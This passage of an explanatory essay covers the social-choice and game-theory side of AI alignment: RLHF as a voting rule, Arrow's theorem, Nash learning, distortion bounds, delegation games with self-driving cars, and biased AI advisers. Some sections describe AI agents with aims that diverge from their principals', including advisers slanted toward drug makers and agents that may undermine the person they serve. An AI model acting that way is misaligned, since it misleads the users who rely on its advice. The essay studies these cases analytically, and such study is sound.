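| **B** | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | **0.7** | **0.31** |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

Raters prefer A to each of its two rivals by 60% to 40%, but B has the highest score in the best fit. The fitted scores imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A. No three scores can reproduce all three win rates.

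The last step is to train the model to earn a high score without straying too far from its starting point. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the model gave answer $y$ before this training, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)},$$

where a larger $k$ means stronger training. If the three answers start out equally likely, the model gives B 51% of the time at $k = 1$ and 95% of the time at $k = 10$. A lead of 0.31 points is enough to make the other two answers rare.

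### Compromise or defeat of the majority

The case for B is that every rater ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as favoring broad acceptability over deep support. It also mentions the standard criticism that the count favors bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate, which fairly describes A.

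A member of the majority could complain that 60% of the raters prefer A and don't get it. B leads because every rater prefers it to C. If the chatbot could not decline to answer, the same raters would choose A.

Whether B is better for the group depends on how much the majority dislikes it. If each rater's utility runs from 0 for their worst answer to 1 for their best, and the majority values B at $b$, then the average utility is 0.6 for A and $0.6b + 0.4$ for B. B is therefore better on average if $b$ is above 1/3. The rankings can't show whether it is, because they are the same when $b$ is 0.1 as when it is 0.9.

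When there are only two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, which can also produce a bad result because it ignores how strongly people prefer each option. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 units. Including it would raise average utility by 3.2 units, but the raters would vote against it four to one.

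### The choice of comparisons

The Borda result so far assumes even sampling. More generally, the fitted score ranks each answer by its win rate against a rival drawn from whatever mix of answers the developer samples. Let $c$ be the share of C in that mix, and count a draw of two identical answers as half a win each. A's win rate minus B's is then

$$0.1(1-c) - 0.4c = 0.1 - 0.5c.$$

B scores highest if C makes up more than a fifth of the sample, and A scores highest if C makes up less. The sampled answers often come from the model itself, so a model that often refuses to answer would produce training data that favors B.

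Paraphrases have a similar effect. If the sample contains four versions of A, one of B and one of C, C's share is a sixth and A wins, although nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. The result depends on how the developer measures similarity.

The way developers record disagreement also affects which answer wins, though it looks like a technical decision. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the rest as noise. The training then ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, a voting rule named after Arthur Copeland. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so cleaning the data this way puts A, the majority's choice, first again.

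### Arrow's theorem

It would be convenient if one voting rule were clearly correct, but Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule has some defect. His theorem is about rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. It sets four conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and consistent, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
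- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. This condition is known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With at least three options and a finite number of people, the only rule that meets all four conditions is a dictatorship, in which the group always adopts one person's strict preferences.

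RLHF meets the first condition, since a developer can fit scores to any mix of raters. It meets the second because numerical scores always form a consistent order. It has no dictator as long as many raters contribute. It fails the fourth condition because the position of A relative to B depends on how raters feel about C.

Unanimity, the third condition, holds only if every answer can have its own score. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so it cannot set each score independently. A crude reward model might multiply an answer's length by a single number. Suppose every rater prefers a 100-word answer to a 120-word one but likes a 400-word answer best. The two comparisons with the 400-word answer outweigh the third, so the fitted number is positive and the model scores the 120-word answer above the 100-word one, even though every rater prefers the shorter one. Real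 reward models are far more flexible, but Halpern and colleagues report proofs that the same failure can occur in richer classes of model.

The failure of independence is easier to defend. B's record against C is weak evidence that people like B, and a rule that meets the fourth condition has to ignore it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, say that the usual lesson from Arrow's theorem is to relax this condition. That leaves many possible rules, and the paper gives an example with 23 voters in which three well-known ones disagree:

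| Voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

The Borda count elects C, ranked pairs elects B, and instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, elects A. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), so whichever option wins, a majority prefers another.

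Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should openly choose such a rule, whom to ask, and what form the feedback should take. They expect this to make systems fairer and more widely accepted, and they warn that improvised methods could create conflict between groups or between the AI systems that represent them. The same questions arise when a developer trains a model on a written list of principles, because someone has to decide who writes the list. The example with 23 voters shows a limit of their argument, since developers can use social choice theory to learn what each rule does but still have to choose one themselves.

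### Raters who misreport

So far we have assumed that the raters are honest. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite studied rules that take any combination of rankings and pick a single winner, where at least three options can win. They proved that unless such a rule is a dictatorship, there are situations in which some voter gets a better result by submitting a false ranking.

In the chatbot example, the majority can make A win if enough of its members, who rank A over B over C, falsely claim to prefer C to B. If these members make up a share $s$ of all raters, B's average win rate falls to $(1.4 - s)/2$, which is below A's 0.6 once $s$ is above 0.2. Just over a third of the majority would therefore need to lie.

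RLHF doesn't fit the theorem exactly, because raters usually compare a few pairs rather than submit full rankings, and the trained model gives different answers with different probabilities instead of always giving the winner. The fit is close when training is strong, because the model then gives the top-scoring answer almost every time. A single rater among thousands has little influence and rarely knows how the others voted. The risk is greater when a company or a political group can coordinate many raters.

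### A game between two models

If a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any single score has to misrepresent at least one of those preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduces a method that does without the score. It sets up a game between two language models. Both answer the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its answer. The trained model is the one that does best against its toughest opponent:

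$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The game is symmetric, so both models play the same strategy in equilibrium and each wins half the time. It follows that no other model can beat $\pi^*$ more than half the time, which is the method's main guarantee. In practice each model also pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, and the payoff becomes

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

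KL measures how far a model's answer probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_0$, and $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that this version has exactly one equilibrium, as long as the models can give only answers that $\pi_0$ could give. The guarantee about winning half the time then applies to the payoff including penalties, so a model that moves further from $\pi_0$ could still win more than half of the comparisons when penalties are ignored.

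In the chatbot example, the equilibrium without penalties is to always give A, because any other answer would lose to A 60 to 40. The mix of sampled answers no longer matters, as long as the developer has accurate win rates for every pair. The Borda count gives B because it measures success against a fixed mix of rival answers, whereas the game lets the opponent choose the most damaging rival.

With the 23 voters, each answer loses to another by majority, so the equilibrium is random. It gives A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C with probability 1/11. C won the Borda count but is the least likely answer in the equilibrium. C's largest margin is over A, but the equilibrium mostly gives B, which beats C.

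Social choice theorists call this rule maximal lotteries. Maura Rivero (2025), in *Essays in Economic Theory and AI*, argues that it is the only rule with random outcomes that satisfies a probabilistic version of Arrow's axioms. Arrow's theorem does not apply to it because it produces a lottery instead of a ranking.

This method can still be unfair to minorities. If 51% of raters prefer one answer to all others, the model gives that answer every time, however much the other 49% dislike it. Students who need the Pell Grant would do no better than under standard training.

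### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much welfare these methods can lose because comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. They assume that each person's utility $u$ for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that a rater prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y) - u(z)))$, so a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any allowed model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces.

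If a rater picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6. Suppose 18.7% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority votes for it 99% of the time and the majority votes against it 61% of the time. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.187, compared with 0.081 for each of the others. If each rater makes only one comparison, the data can't distinguish the special answer from the rest. With a large number of answers, any method will almost certainly choose a different one, whose average utility is lower by a factor of 2.3.

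The loss comes from the shape of $\sigma$. The minority has ten times as much at stake per person, but its votes shift the result only about four times as much, because a probability can't go above 100%. Pushing the example to its limit gives a lower bound for every method that sees one comparison per rater:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This bound is about 2.34 at $\beta = 4.6$ and close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. Nash learning achieves it exactly. Its model wins at least half the time against every allowed model, including the one with the highest average utility. At $\beta = 4.6$, a rival that wins at most half the time has at most 2.34 times the average utility.

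| Method | Model free to change | Model held near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | At least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, at most order $\beta^2$ | Can grow exponentially in $\beta$, or without limit |
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| Best possible with one comparison per rater | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |

The bounds for standard RLHF also apply to direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. At $\beta = 4.6$, the upper bound for a model that is free to change is about 5.5.

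The exponential loss requires a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the model can give. Suppose 99% of the sampled answers are $c$, which the model almost never gives and cannot learn to give often, so the real choice is between $a$ and $b$. Of the raters, 96% value $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.22 and $b$ at 0, and the other 4% value only $b$, at 1. Both $a$ and $b$ usually lose to $c$, but $b$ wins 4.9% of the time and $a$ only 4.6%, because the minority strongly prefers $b$ to $c$. So $b$ gets the higher score and the model learns to give it. Its average utility is 0.04, about a fifth of what $a$ would provide. If the developer had asked raters to compare $a$ with $b$ directly, 70% of them would have chosen $a$.

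This is a worst case, and possibly an unusual one. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard RLHF can be when the sampled answers come from the starting model itself. The loss can be unlimited only if the developer chooses the two answers in a pair jointly rather than drawing each at random. They point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, fits the same kind of score and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

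The analysis also relies on a debatable way of comparing people. Since $\beta$ is the same for everyone, it treats a rater who chooses erratically as someone who doesn't care much, even if that rater is tired and has a lot at stake. More information from each rater would help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population. A developer could then maximize any welfare function, including ones that favor the worst-off.

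### Voting on the effects

In August 2026, Ariel Procaccia and three co-authors proposed to start from what a model does to each person. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two options. Let $\alpha_z$ be a list of the differences between the options in choice $z$, such as distance or need, and let $\theta_n$ be the list of weights that person $n$ puts on those differences. The model has its own weights $\theta$ and picks the first option with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta)$. Its impact vector is

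$$\psi = E_z\big[\alpha_z\,(\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2})\big],$$

and person $n$'s welfare, compared with a model that tosses a coin, is $\theta_n \cdot \psi$.

Welfare is a complicated function of the model's weights but a linear function of its impact, and the set of possible impacts is convex. Finding the impact with the highest welfare is therefore a standard optimization problem, and the developer can limit harm by adding linear constraints.

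Suppose a model distributes donated food on behalf of three people. It often has to choose between a poorer recipient and a nearer one. Always choosing the poorer one is worth 5 to Ann and −2 each to Ben and Cat, while always choosing the nearer one is worth −5 to Ann and 2 each to Ben and Cat. The model also chooses between delivering today and tomorrow, and always delivering today is worth 1 to each person. Under every rule in the table, the model delivers today.

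| Rule | Chooses the poorer recipient | Ann | Ben | Cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Always | 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Highest total with nobody below 0 | 75% of the time | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Follow a person picked at random | 33% of the time | −0.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.67 |

The second rule is equivalent to raising Ben's and Cat's weights in the sum from 1 to 1.25. The third has the lowest total but is the only strategyproof rule of the three, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. Under the first rule, Ben could claim that his loss was 4 instead of 2, and the model would switch to the nearer recipient. Under the third, only the side he takes matters. The third rule can reduce the total a lot, because following random people ignores how much is at stake, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its worst-case distortion has no limit.

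They also show that RLHF amounts to the third rule if raters choose without error, training and use involve the same mix of choices, and the same pool of raters labels every choice. RLHF would then be strategyproof, which seems to contradict the chatbot example, but the two cases differ in how people use the model. If the model sometimes has to choose between B and C, a rater who prefers B but votes for C makes it choose C more often, which is worse for that rater. A chatbot that can always give A never has to choose between B and C, so the false vote doesn't harm the rater. The paper cites work by Kleine Buening and colleagues that shows strategic raters can manipulate standard RLHF and offers an approximately strategyproof alternative.

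Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to four sets of human choices, including 2,387 people's comparisons of language-model answers. The rule with the highest total welfare, RLHF and the random rule all left some of these people worse off than a coin toss would. A floor on welfare prevented this but lowered the average, mostly because accommodating a few people's preferences reduced other people's welfare. These figures are estimates based on the choices, and nobody measured how the answers affected people's lives. The method also requires knowing each person's preferences and assumes that a weighted sum of features can describe them.

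### A different model for each user

Much of this conflict would disappear if people didn't have to share a model. In the chatbot example, the developer could give A to the 60% who want it and B to the other 40%, and everyone would get their first choice. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A developer can train separate reward models for groups of raters, or estimate each user's preferences from a few comparisons and adapt a shared model to them. It can also show several answers side by side.

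This seems better than any voting rule for a private question because it doesn't force the majority's taste on anyone. But it has drawbacks, such as users hearing only what they already believe.

Giving each person their own model can't work for the food donations, because each donation goes to only one recipient. Ann's model and Ben's could recommend different recipients, and someone would still have to choose one. The same applies to kidneys, another of the four cases that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied. Even a private conversation can affect other people. If a landlord asks for help with writing a misleading lease, a model that adapts perfectly to the landlord will harm the tenant, who had no say in its training. A developer can prevent this by setting limits that apply to every version of the model, but people disagree about those limits too, and personal models can't resolve that disagreement.

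## Self-driving cars that choose routes for their passengers

If everyone had their own AI agent, people would no longer have to agree on what a single machine should do. But the agents would still affect one another, and each might misjudge what its principal wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies both problems in one model. In a delegation game, every principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Each outcome gives payoffs to both agents and principals. The agents choose according to their own payoffs, but outcomes are judged by the principals' welfare.

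### Two cars and two roads

Suppose Dana and Eli each ride in a self-driving car that can take the Autobahn or a beachfront road. Each car's payoff is based on speed and comfort, and is 6 for the Autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. If both cars take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the Autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers have their own preferences. In the table, the payoffs for Dana and her car come first.

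| Dana's car | Eli's car | Cars get | Cars' average | Passengers get | Passengers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | **5** |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

Each car does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does. It gets 3 rather than 2 if the other car is also on the Autobahn, and 6 rather than 0 if it isn't. Both cars therefore take the Autobahn and get 3 each, although they would average 4 if they split up, which Sourbut and colleagues call their maximal welfare. The ideal welfare, 6 each, is unreachable because only one car can have the Autobahn to itself.

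Dana and Eli average 2.5, half of what they would get if Dana's car took the beachfront and Eli's took the Autobahn. This is partly a failure of cooperation, since the cars end up in a traffic jam that both would prefer to avoid. It is also a failure of control, because Dana's car prefers the Autobahn on a day when she would be better off on the beachfront.

Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the other. If the cars learned to take different routes, they would have no joint reason to prefer either car for the Autobahn, so the passengers could average either 3 or 5. If each car instead adopted its passenger's payoffs, the best outcome would be an equilibrium, but so would the outcome with the routes swapped. Dana and Eli would get 3 each in that case, and neither car could do better by switching routes alone.

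### Four measures

Both kinds of failure can come from the agents' objectives or from their abilities. A single car may have the wrong objective, or it may have the right one but plan badly. Two cars may have conflicting objectives, or they may be unable to reach an arrangement that would suit both. Sourbut and colleagues define a separate measure for each of these four problems, with 1 as the best score.

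**Individual alignment** is how closely an agent's aims match its principal's. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so the two sets of payoffs first need a common scale. The paper's worked example subtracts the midpoint $c$ between a party's lowest and highest payoff, and then divides by $m$, the largest distance from that midpoint:

$$u_\nu = \frac{u-c}{m}.$$

In the order of the table, the payoffs of Dana's car become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and Dana's own become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap is 4/3, in the outcome that is best for Dana and slightly below the midpoint for her car. With a hat for principals and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ for the largest gap, the measure is

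$$\mathrm{IA}_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat u^i_\nu - u^i_\nu \rVert.$$

Dana's car scores 1/3 and Eli's 5/6.

**Individual capability** is how well an agent pursues its own aims, whatever they are. It is the agent's position between its worst and its best response to what the others do:

$$\mathrm{IC}_i = \frac{\text{payoff} - \text{worst response}}{\text{best response} - \text{worst response}}.$$

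If Eli's car is on the Autobahn, Dana's car can get 3 or 2, depending on its route. If Dana's car chose by tossing a coin, it would average 2.5 and score 0.5.

**Collective alignment** is how similar the agents' aims are to one another. It compares each agent with an imaginary agent $\mu$ that wants the highest total, and it gives more weight to agents whose payoffs vary more:

$$\mathrm{CA} = 1 - \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\lVert \mu - u^i_\nu \rVert, \quad \text{where } \mu = \frac{\sum_i (u^i - c_i)}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

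The cars score 1/3. They agree that a jam on the beachfront is the worst outcome, but each wants the Autobahn for itself.

**Collective capability** is how far the agents get beyond the worst equilibrium. Let $w_\star$ be the agents' maximal welfare and $w_0$ their welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium, the two quantities that the price of anarchy compares. Let $w_\epsilon$ be the lowest welfare that is possible given each agent's individual errors. The agents have a collective capability of CC if they can be relied on for a welfare of at least

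$$w_\epsilon + \mathrm{CC}\,(w_\star - w_0).$$

For two cars that make no errors, this runs from 3 at CC = 0 to 4 at CC = 1.

One could object that this last definition records cooperation without explaining it. If the cars could exchange signals, a game theorist would normally treat this as a different game with more actions. Sourbut and colleagues considered this approach but rejected it because it would mix up what the agents want with how well they work together. With their definitions, any one of the four scores can change while the other three stay the same.

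The scores depend on how the size of a disagreement is measured. The largest gap is easy to calculate, but two parties can count as completely opposed under it even when their preferences are not exact opposites. The experiments used Euclidean distance, with payoffs centred on their mean. By that measure, Dana's car would score 0.24 and Eli's 0.90.

### The bound on the passengers' loss

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average welfare $\hat w$ can fall below the best they could have had, $\hat w_\star$:

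$$\hat w_\star - \hat w \;\leq\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i(1-\mathrm{IA}_i) \;+\; r^*(w_0 - w_\epsilon) \;+\; r^*(1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star - w_0) \;+\; R.$$

The first term covers agents with the wrong aims. Each agent's misalignment counts in proportion to $\hat m_i$, which is how much its principal's payoffs vary. There are $n$ principals, and $K$ is a constant that depends on how distance is measured (here it is 1). The second term covers individual errors, and the third covers the gains from cooperation that the agents miss. Both are in the agents' units, so $r^*$, which lies between the lowest and highest of the ratios $\hat m_i/m_i$, converts them into the principals' units. The remainder $R$ arises when these ratios differ, so that the agents' total gives people different weights than the principals' total does. $R$ can be made zero if the ratios are all equal or if the agents all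 want the same thing.

For the two cars on the Autobahn, with $r^* = 2/3$, the terms come to the following.

| Source of loss | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|
| Aims of Dana's car | 1.33 |
| Aims of Eli's car | 1.00 |
| Individual errors | 0 |
| Missed cooperation | 0.67 |
| Unequal weights | 0.67 |
| Total | 3.67 |
| Actual loss | 2.50 |

Eli's car adds almost as much as Dana's, even though its objective is much closer to its passenger's. Eli's payoffs range from 0 to 6 and Dana's only from 2 to 4, so the same degree of misalignment could reduce his payoff by three times as much.

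The bound correctly guarantees the passengers an average of at least 5 − 3.67 = 1.33, but this guarantee is useless here because every combination of roads gives them at least 1.5. The theorem is more useful for identifying what can cause a loss than for predicting its size.

Collective alignment ($\mathrm{CA}$) matters mainly for a second bound, on the gap between ideal and maximal welfare, which is at most $\frac{K}{n}\sum_i m_i\,(1-\mathrm{CA})$. For the cars, this bound is 2, which equals the actual gap between the ideal welfare of 6 and the maximal welfare of 4.

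### Perfect control and almost total loss

Principals can lose nearly everything even if each agent wants exactly what its principal wants and never makes an individual error. Sourbut and colleagues show this with an extreme prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 0.99 if they cooperate and 0.01 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. The only equilibrium is for both to defect. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so the principals lose 98% of the possible range, and other payoffs can bring the loss as close to 100% as one likes.

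Agents with nearly identical aims can still do badly in equilibrium. In a version of the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and both receive the lower of the two. If the numbers differ, the agent with the lower number gets 2 extra and the other loses 1, so their payoffs never differ by more than 3. The best reply to 100 is 99, the best reply to 99 is 98, and so on down. In the only equilibrium, both say 1 and receive 1 each, when they could have had 100 each by both saying 100. As the range of numbers grows, collective alignment approaches a perfect score, while the share of the achievable payoff that the agents lose approaches 100%.

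These examples matter for AI safety because much of the research on alignment concerns one system and one person. A developer could fully align each agent with its own customer, and the customers could still do badly when their agents interact. The examples don't show that this is likely, since Sourbut and colleagues chose worst-case games.

### Small errors that add up

A single agent that gets 90% of what is available loses 10%. With several agents, each one's errors change what is available to the others, and the losses can be much larger. Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C, and each gets 1,000 if both choose A. If both choose B, each gets 9, which is 90% of the 10 it would get by choosing A against a partner who chooses B. Choosing C against that partner would get it 0. A is the best choice whatever the partner does, so perfectly capable agents get 1,000 each.

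If both agents choose B, each gets 9 out of a possible 10 given the other's choice, so each has an individual capability of 0.9. Yet together they lose more than 99% of what they could have had. Each agent's error looks small when measured individually because the other agent's error has already removed most of the value. Sourbut and colleagues prove that games like this exist for any error rate above zero.

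Errors do less harm in many games. If every set of nearly optimal strategies is close to a true equilibrium, the loss from errors is at most proportional to the distance between them. In the two-car game, small errors even help the cars. If Dana's car takes the beachfront by mistake one time in ten, it leaves the Autobahn free for Eli's, and the cars' average rises from 3 to 3.1.

### Perfect scores and unequal weights

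If all the agents are individually and collectively capable, they reach the highest possible total of their own payoffs. If they are also perfectly aligned with their principals, the theorem guarantees that the result is Pareto-optimal for the principals, but not that it gives the principals their highest total payoff.

Suppose Dana and Eli now both want the Autobahn to themselves, and Dana wants it slightly more because she has a train to catch. Each car has exactly its passenger's preferences, but the maker of Eli's car writes them in numbers ten times as large. Multiplying by ten doesn't change what Eli's car prefers, so its alignment score is still perfect.

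| Autobahn goes to | Dana gets | Eli gets | Passengers' total | Cars' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 6 | 2 | **8** | 6 + 20 = 26 |
| Eli | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 + 50 = **52** |

The cars cooperate perfectly and give Eli the Autobahn every time. This outcome is efficient, because any change would make Eli worse off, so any objection to it must be about how it distributes the gains. The cars are certain to choose the routes with the highest total utility for the passengers only if the ratio of a passenger's strength of preference to their car's is the same for everyone.

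Adding up the cars' payoffs can be meaningful even if software has no strength of preference. Sourbut and colleagues concede that an artificial agent's utility may not measure well-being. But they point out that agents who cooperate still have to settle on one of many Pareto-optimal deals, and that one can describe such a deal as maximizing some weighted sum of their utilities. The weights then summarise how the agents settled on the deal, whether through instructions, exchange rates or one agent's greater skill at bargaining. The passengers still have a practical problem, because testing each car separately against its own passenger's preferences would not reveal that Dana's car always gives way.

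### Random games

Sourbut and colleagues also tested the theory on computer-generated games. They varied one measure at a time, kept the others at 0.9, and generated 25 random games at each step, each with about ten outcomes. The principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. Further runs with up to 1,000 outcomes showed the same general pattern, but the bounds were looser in larger games and when the other measures were low.

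The theorem guarantees that the bounds hold in every game, so these runs mainly show how welfare behaves in typical cases. The cases are also artificial, because the payoffs were random numbers, the agents used only fixed choices rather than random ones, and no AI system took part.

In practice nobody has the full payoff tables, so the researchers also used 100 random games, with between 10 and 10,000 outcomes each, to test how well the measures can be estimated from a sample of outcomes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because an observer only has to compare the payoffs of agents and principals in the outcomes that occurred. Capability depends on what the agents could have achieved instead, and if they always perform at the same level, those outcomes may never appear in the data. The observer also has to see the agents acting both alone and together, because an agent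 that plans well on its own may cooperate badly.

Even unlimited data gives only an upper bound on capability. For agents with non-negative payoffs, the proposed estimate of collective capability is the lowest average welfare observed divided by the highest. Suppose the cars have no collective capability and an observer sees every outcome consistent with that, with average welfare ranging from 3 to 4. The estimate is 0.75, although the true score is 0. To estimate capability, the observer must also know the cars' payoffs in each observed outcome. Estimating individual alignment requires the passengers' payoffs as well, and this information would be hard to get for real cars.

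### Repeated trips

The model covers a single trip, while real cars meet every day. They could take turns on the Autobahn and go back to jamming it forever if either broke the arrangement. A car whose turn it is to take the beachfront gets 2 today and 6 tomorrow, and this is worth more than a steady 3 if

$$\frac{2+6\delta}{1-\delta^2} \geq \frac{3}{1-\delta},$$

which works out to $\delta \geq 1/3$. Moderately patient cars could therefore average 4 without any special ability to cooperate. With the passengers' original payoffs, Dana and Eli would then average 4 as well. They would do better still if Dana's car always took the beachfront, but her car would refuse, because it would get 2 a day instead of 3. In its conclusion, *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* lists games with many steps as future work, along with principals who act and agents who serve more than one person.

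### Principals who choose what to say

If Dana's car misreads her preferences, she might exaggerate how much she likes the sea until it takes the beachfront. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, analyses this kind of behavior in a model where a principal gives a report to an agent, which turns the report into an action. The most the principal can gain by lying is the difference in value to her between the best action that any report could produce and the action that an honest report produces. Honesty is therefore optimal exactly when an honest report already produces the best of those actions for her.

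A safety limit on an agent can therefore give its principal a reason to misreport. Suppose an advertiser's best bid in an auction is half of what the advertisement is worth to it, but its bidding agent has a rule never to bid more than 40% of the reported value. The agent will bid too little if the advertiser is honest, but the advertiser can get its best bid by reporting 1.25 times the true value. Dube proves that whenever such a limit changes what the agent does for an honest principal but leaves the best action attainable, honesty is no longer optimal.

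Dube then imposed a limit of this kind on language models from five providers. With every model, a principal who reported honestly missed some of the possible gain, and inflating the report recovered it. Unlike the random games, this test used deployed models, though the limit was Dube's own. The calculation considers one principal's gain while the others stay honest, so it doesn't show what happens to average welfare if everyone inflates their reports.

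### Other patterns of delegation

Dana and Eli might share a single car. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review of sixty years of research on incentives, describes results for several principals who each pay part of one agent's costs. If Dana could make a profit of 3 by controlling the car alone and Eli a profit of 4, they can share it only if some route leaves them with at least 7 in total. Before paying the car, Dana must also earn at least 3 from that route and Eli at least 4. When their interests are nearly opposed, one of them pays all the costs, overpays the car and decides alone.

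One person can also have several agents. In *ALIGN* (2026), language models propose answers to a principal, who ranks the answers. The paper proves that if the agents' aims don't conflict with the principal's, then for any arrangement with one agent there is an arrangement with several that serves the principal at least as well in equilibrium. Without that assumption, the agents may submit answers that undermine the principal. An agent may also pass its task on to another agent. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) extends the idea of a gap between an agent's objective and its principal's welfare to these chains, in which every agent ultimately acts for the person at the start.

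Sourbut and colleagues assume that principals hand over every decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyses whether to do so when someone is unsure of an agent's alignment, accuracy and reach. An agent whose aims differ somewhat from Dana's may still be worth using if it knows the traffic much better than she does.

The use of average welfare is harder to fix by adding more agents or principals. The average can hide a very large loss for one passenger, and it leaves out people who have no agent in the game, such as residents of the beachfront road. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats whose interests count as a separate source of misalignment, alongside wrong objectives and missing information. A system can work almost perfectly, and openly, for one group at the expense of another.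 LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance, since institutions have to decide who counts as a principal. For the two cars, a planner would have to make that decision before calculating any of the four scores.

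## A user who consults several AI advisers, each with its own bias

Many AI systems only give advice and leave the decision to the user, and a user who distrusts one adviser can ask another. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that consulting several advisers can protect her even if each would score badly on a measure of individual alignment.

### A doctor and two drug makers

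Their opening example is a doctor who consults medical AI systems that want patients to get good treatment but also favor particular companies' drugs. In a small numerical version, Nora must prescribe drug A or drug B. A is right for 60% of her patients and B for the other 40%. A test shows which drug a patient needs, but only her two AI advisers can read it. Nora gets 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Both advisers share this aim, but each also has a bias. One, Plus, gets an extra $b$ whenever she prescribes A. The other, Minus, loses $b$ whenever she does, which amounts to a bias toward B.

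A bias below 1 would do no harm, because the adviser would still prefer the right drug to its favorite. Let $b = 2$, so that Plus always prefers A and Minus always prefers B.

Each developer commits in advance to a rule for what its adviser says after each test result, much as a company does when it releases a model with fixed weights. Nora knows the rules, perhaps from experience, and prescribes whichever drug is more likely to be right given what the advisers tell her.

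If Plus were Nora's only adviser, it would give her no information, because without any she prescribes A every time. Minus alone would recommend B for every patient who needs B and for two thirds of those who need A. Its recommendation of B would then be right exactly half the time, which is just enough for Nora to follow it if she breaks ties in favor of B. With either adviser alone, she is right 60% of the time, the same as with no advice.

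| What Nora learns | Right drug | Prescribes A | Plus gets | Minus gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 100% | 2.6 | −1.4 |
| Minus's slanted advice | 60% | 20% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| The test result | 100% | 60% | 2.2 | −0.2 |

When she consults both, neither bad outcome is stable. If she learns nothing, Minus can raise its payoff from −1.4 to −0.2 by revealing the test result. If she hears only Minus's slanted advice, Plus can raise its payoff from 1.0 to 2.2 by revealing the result.

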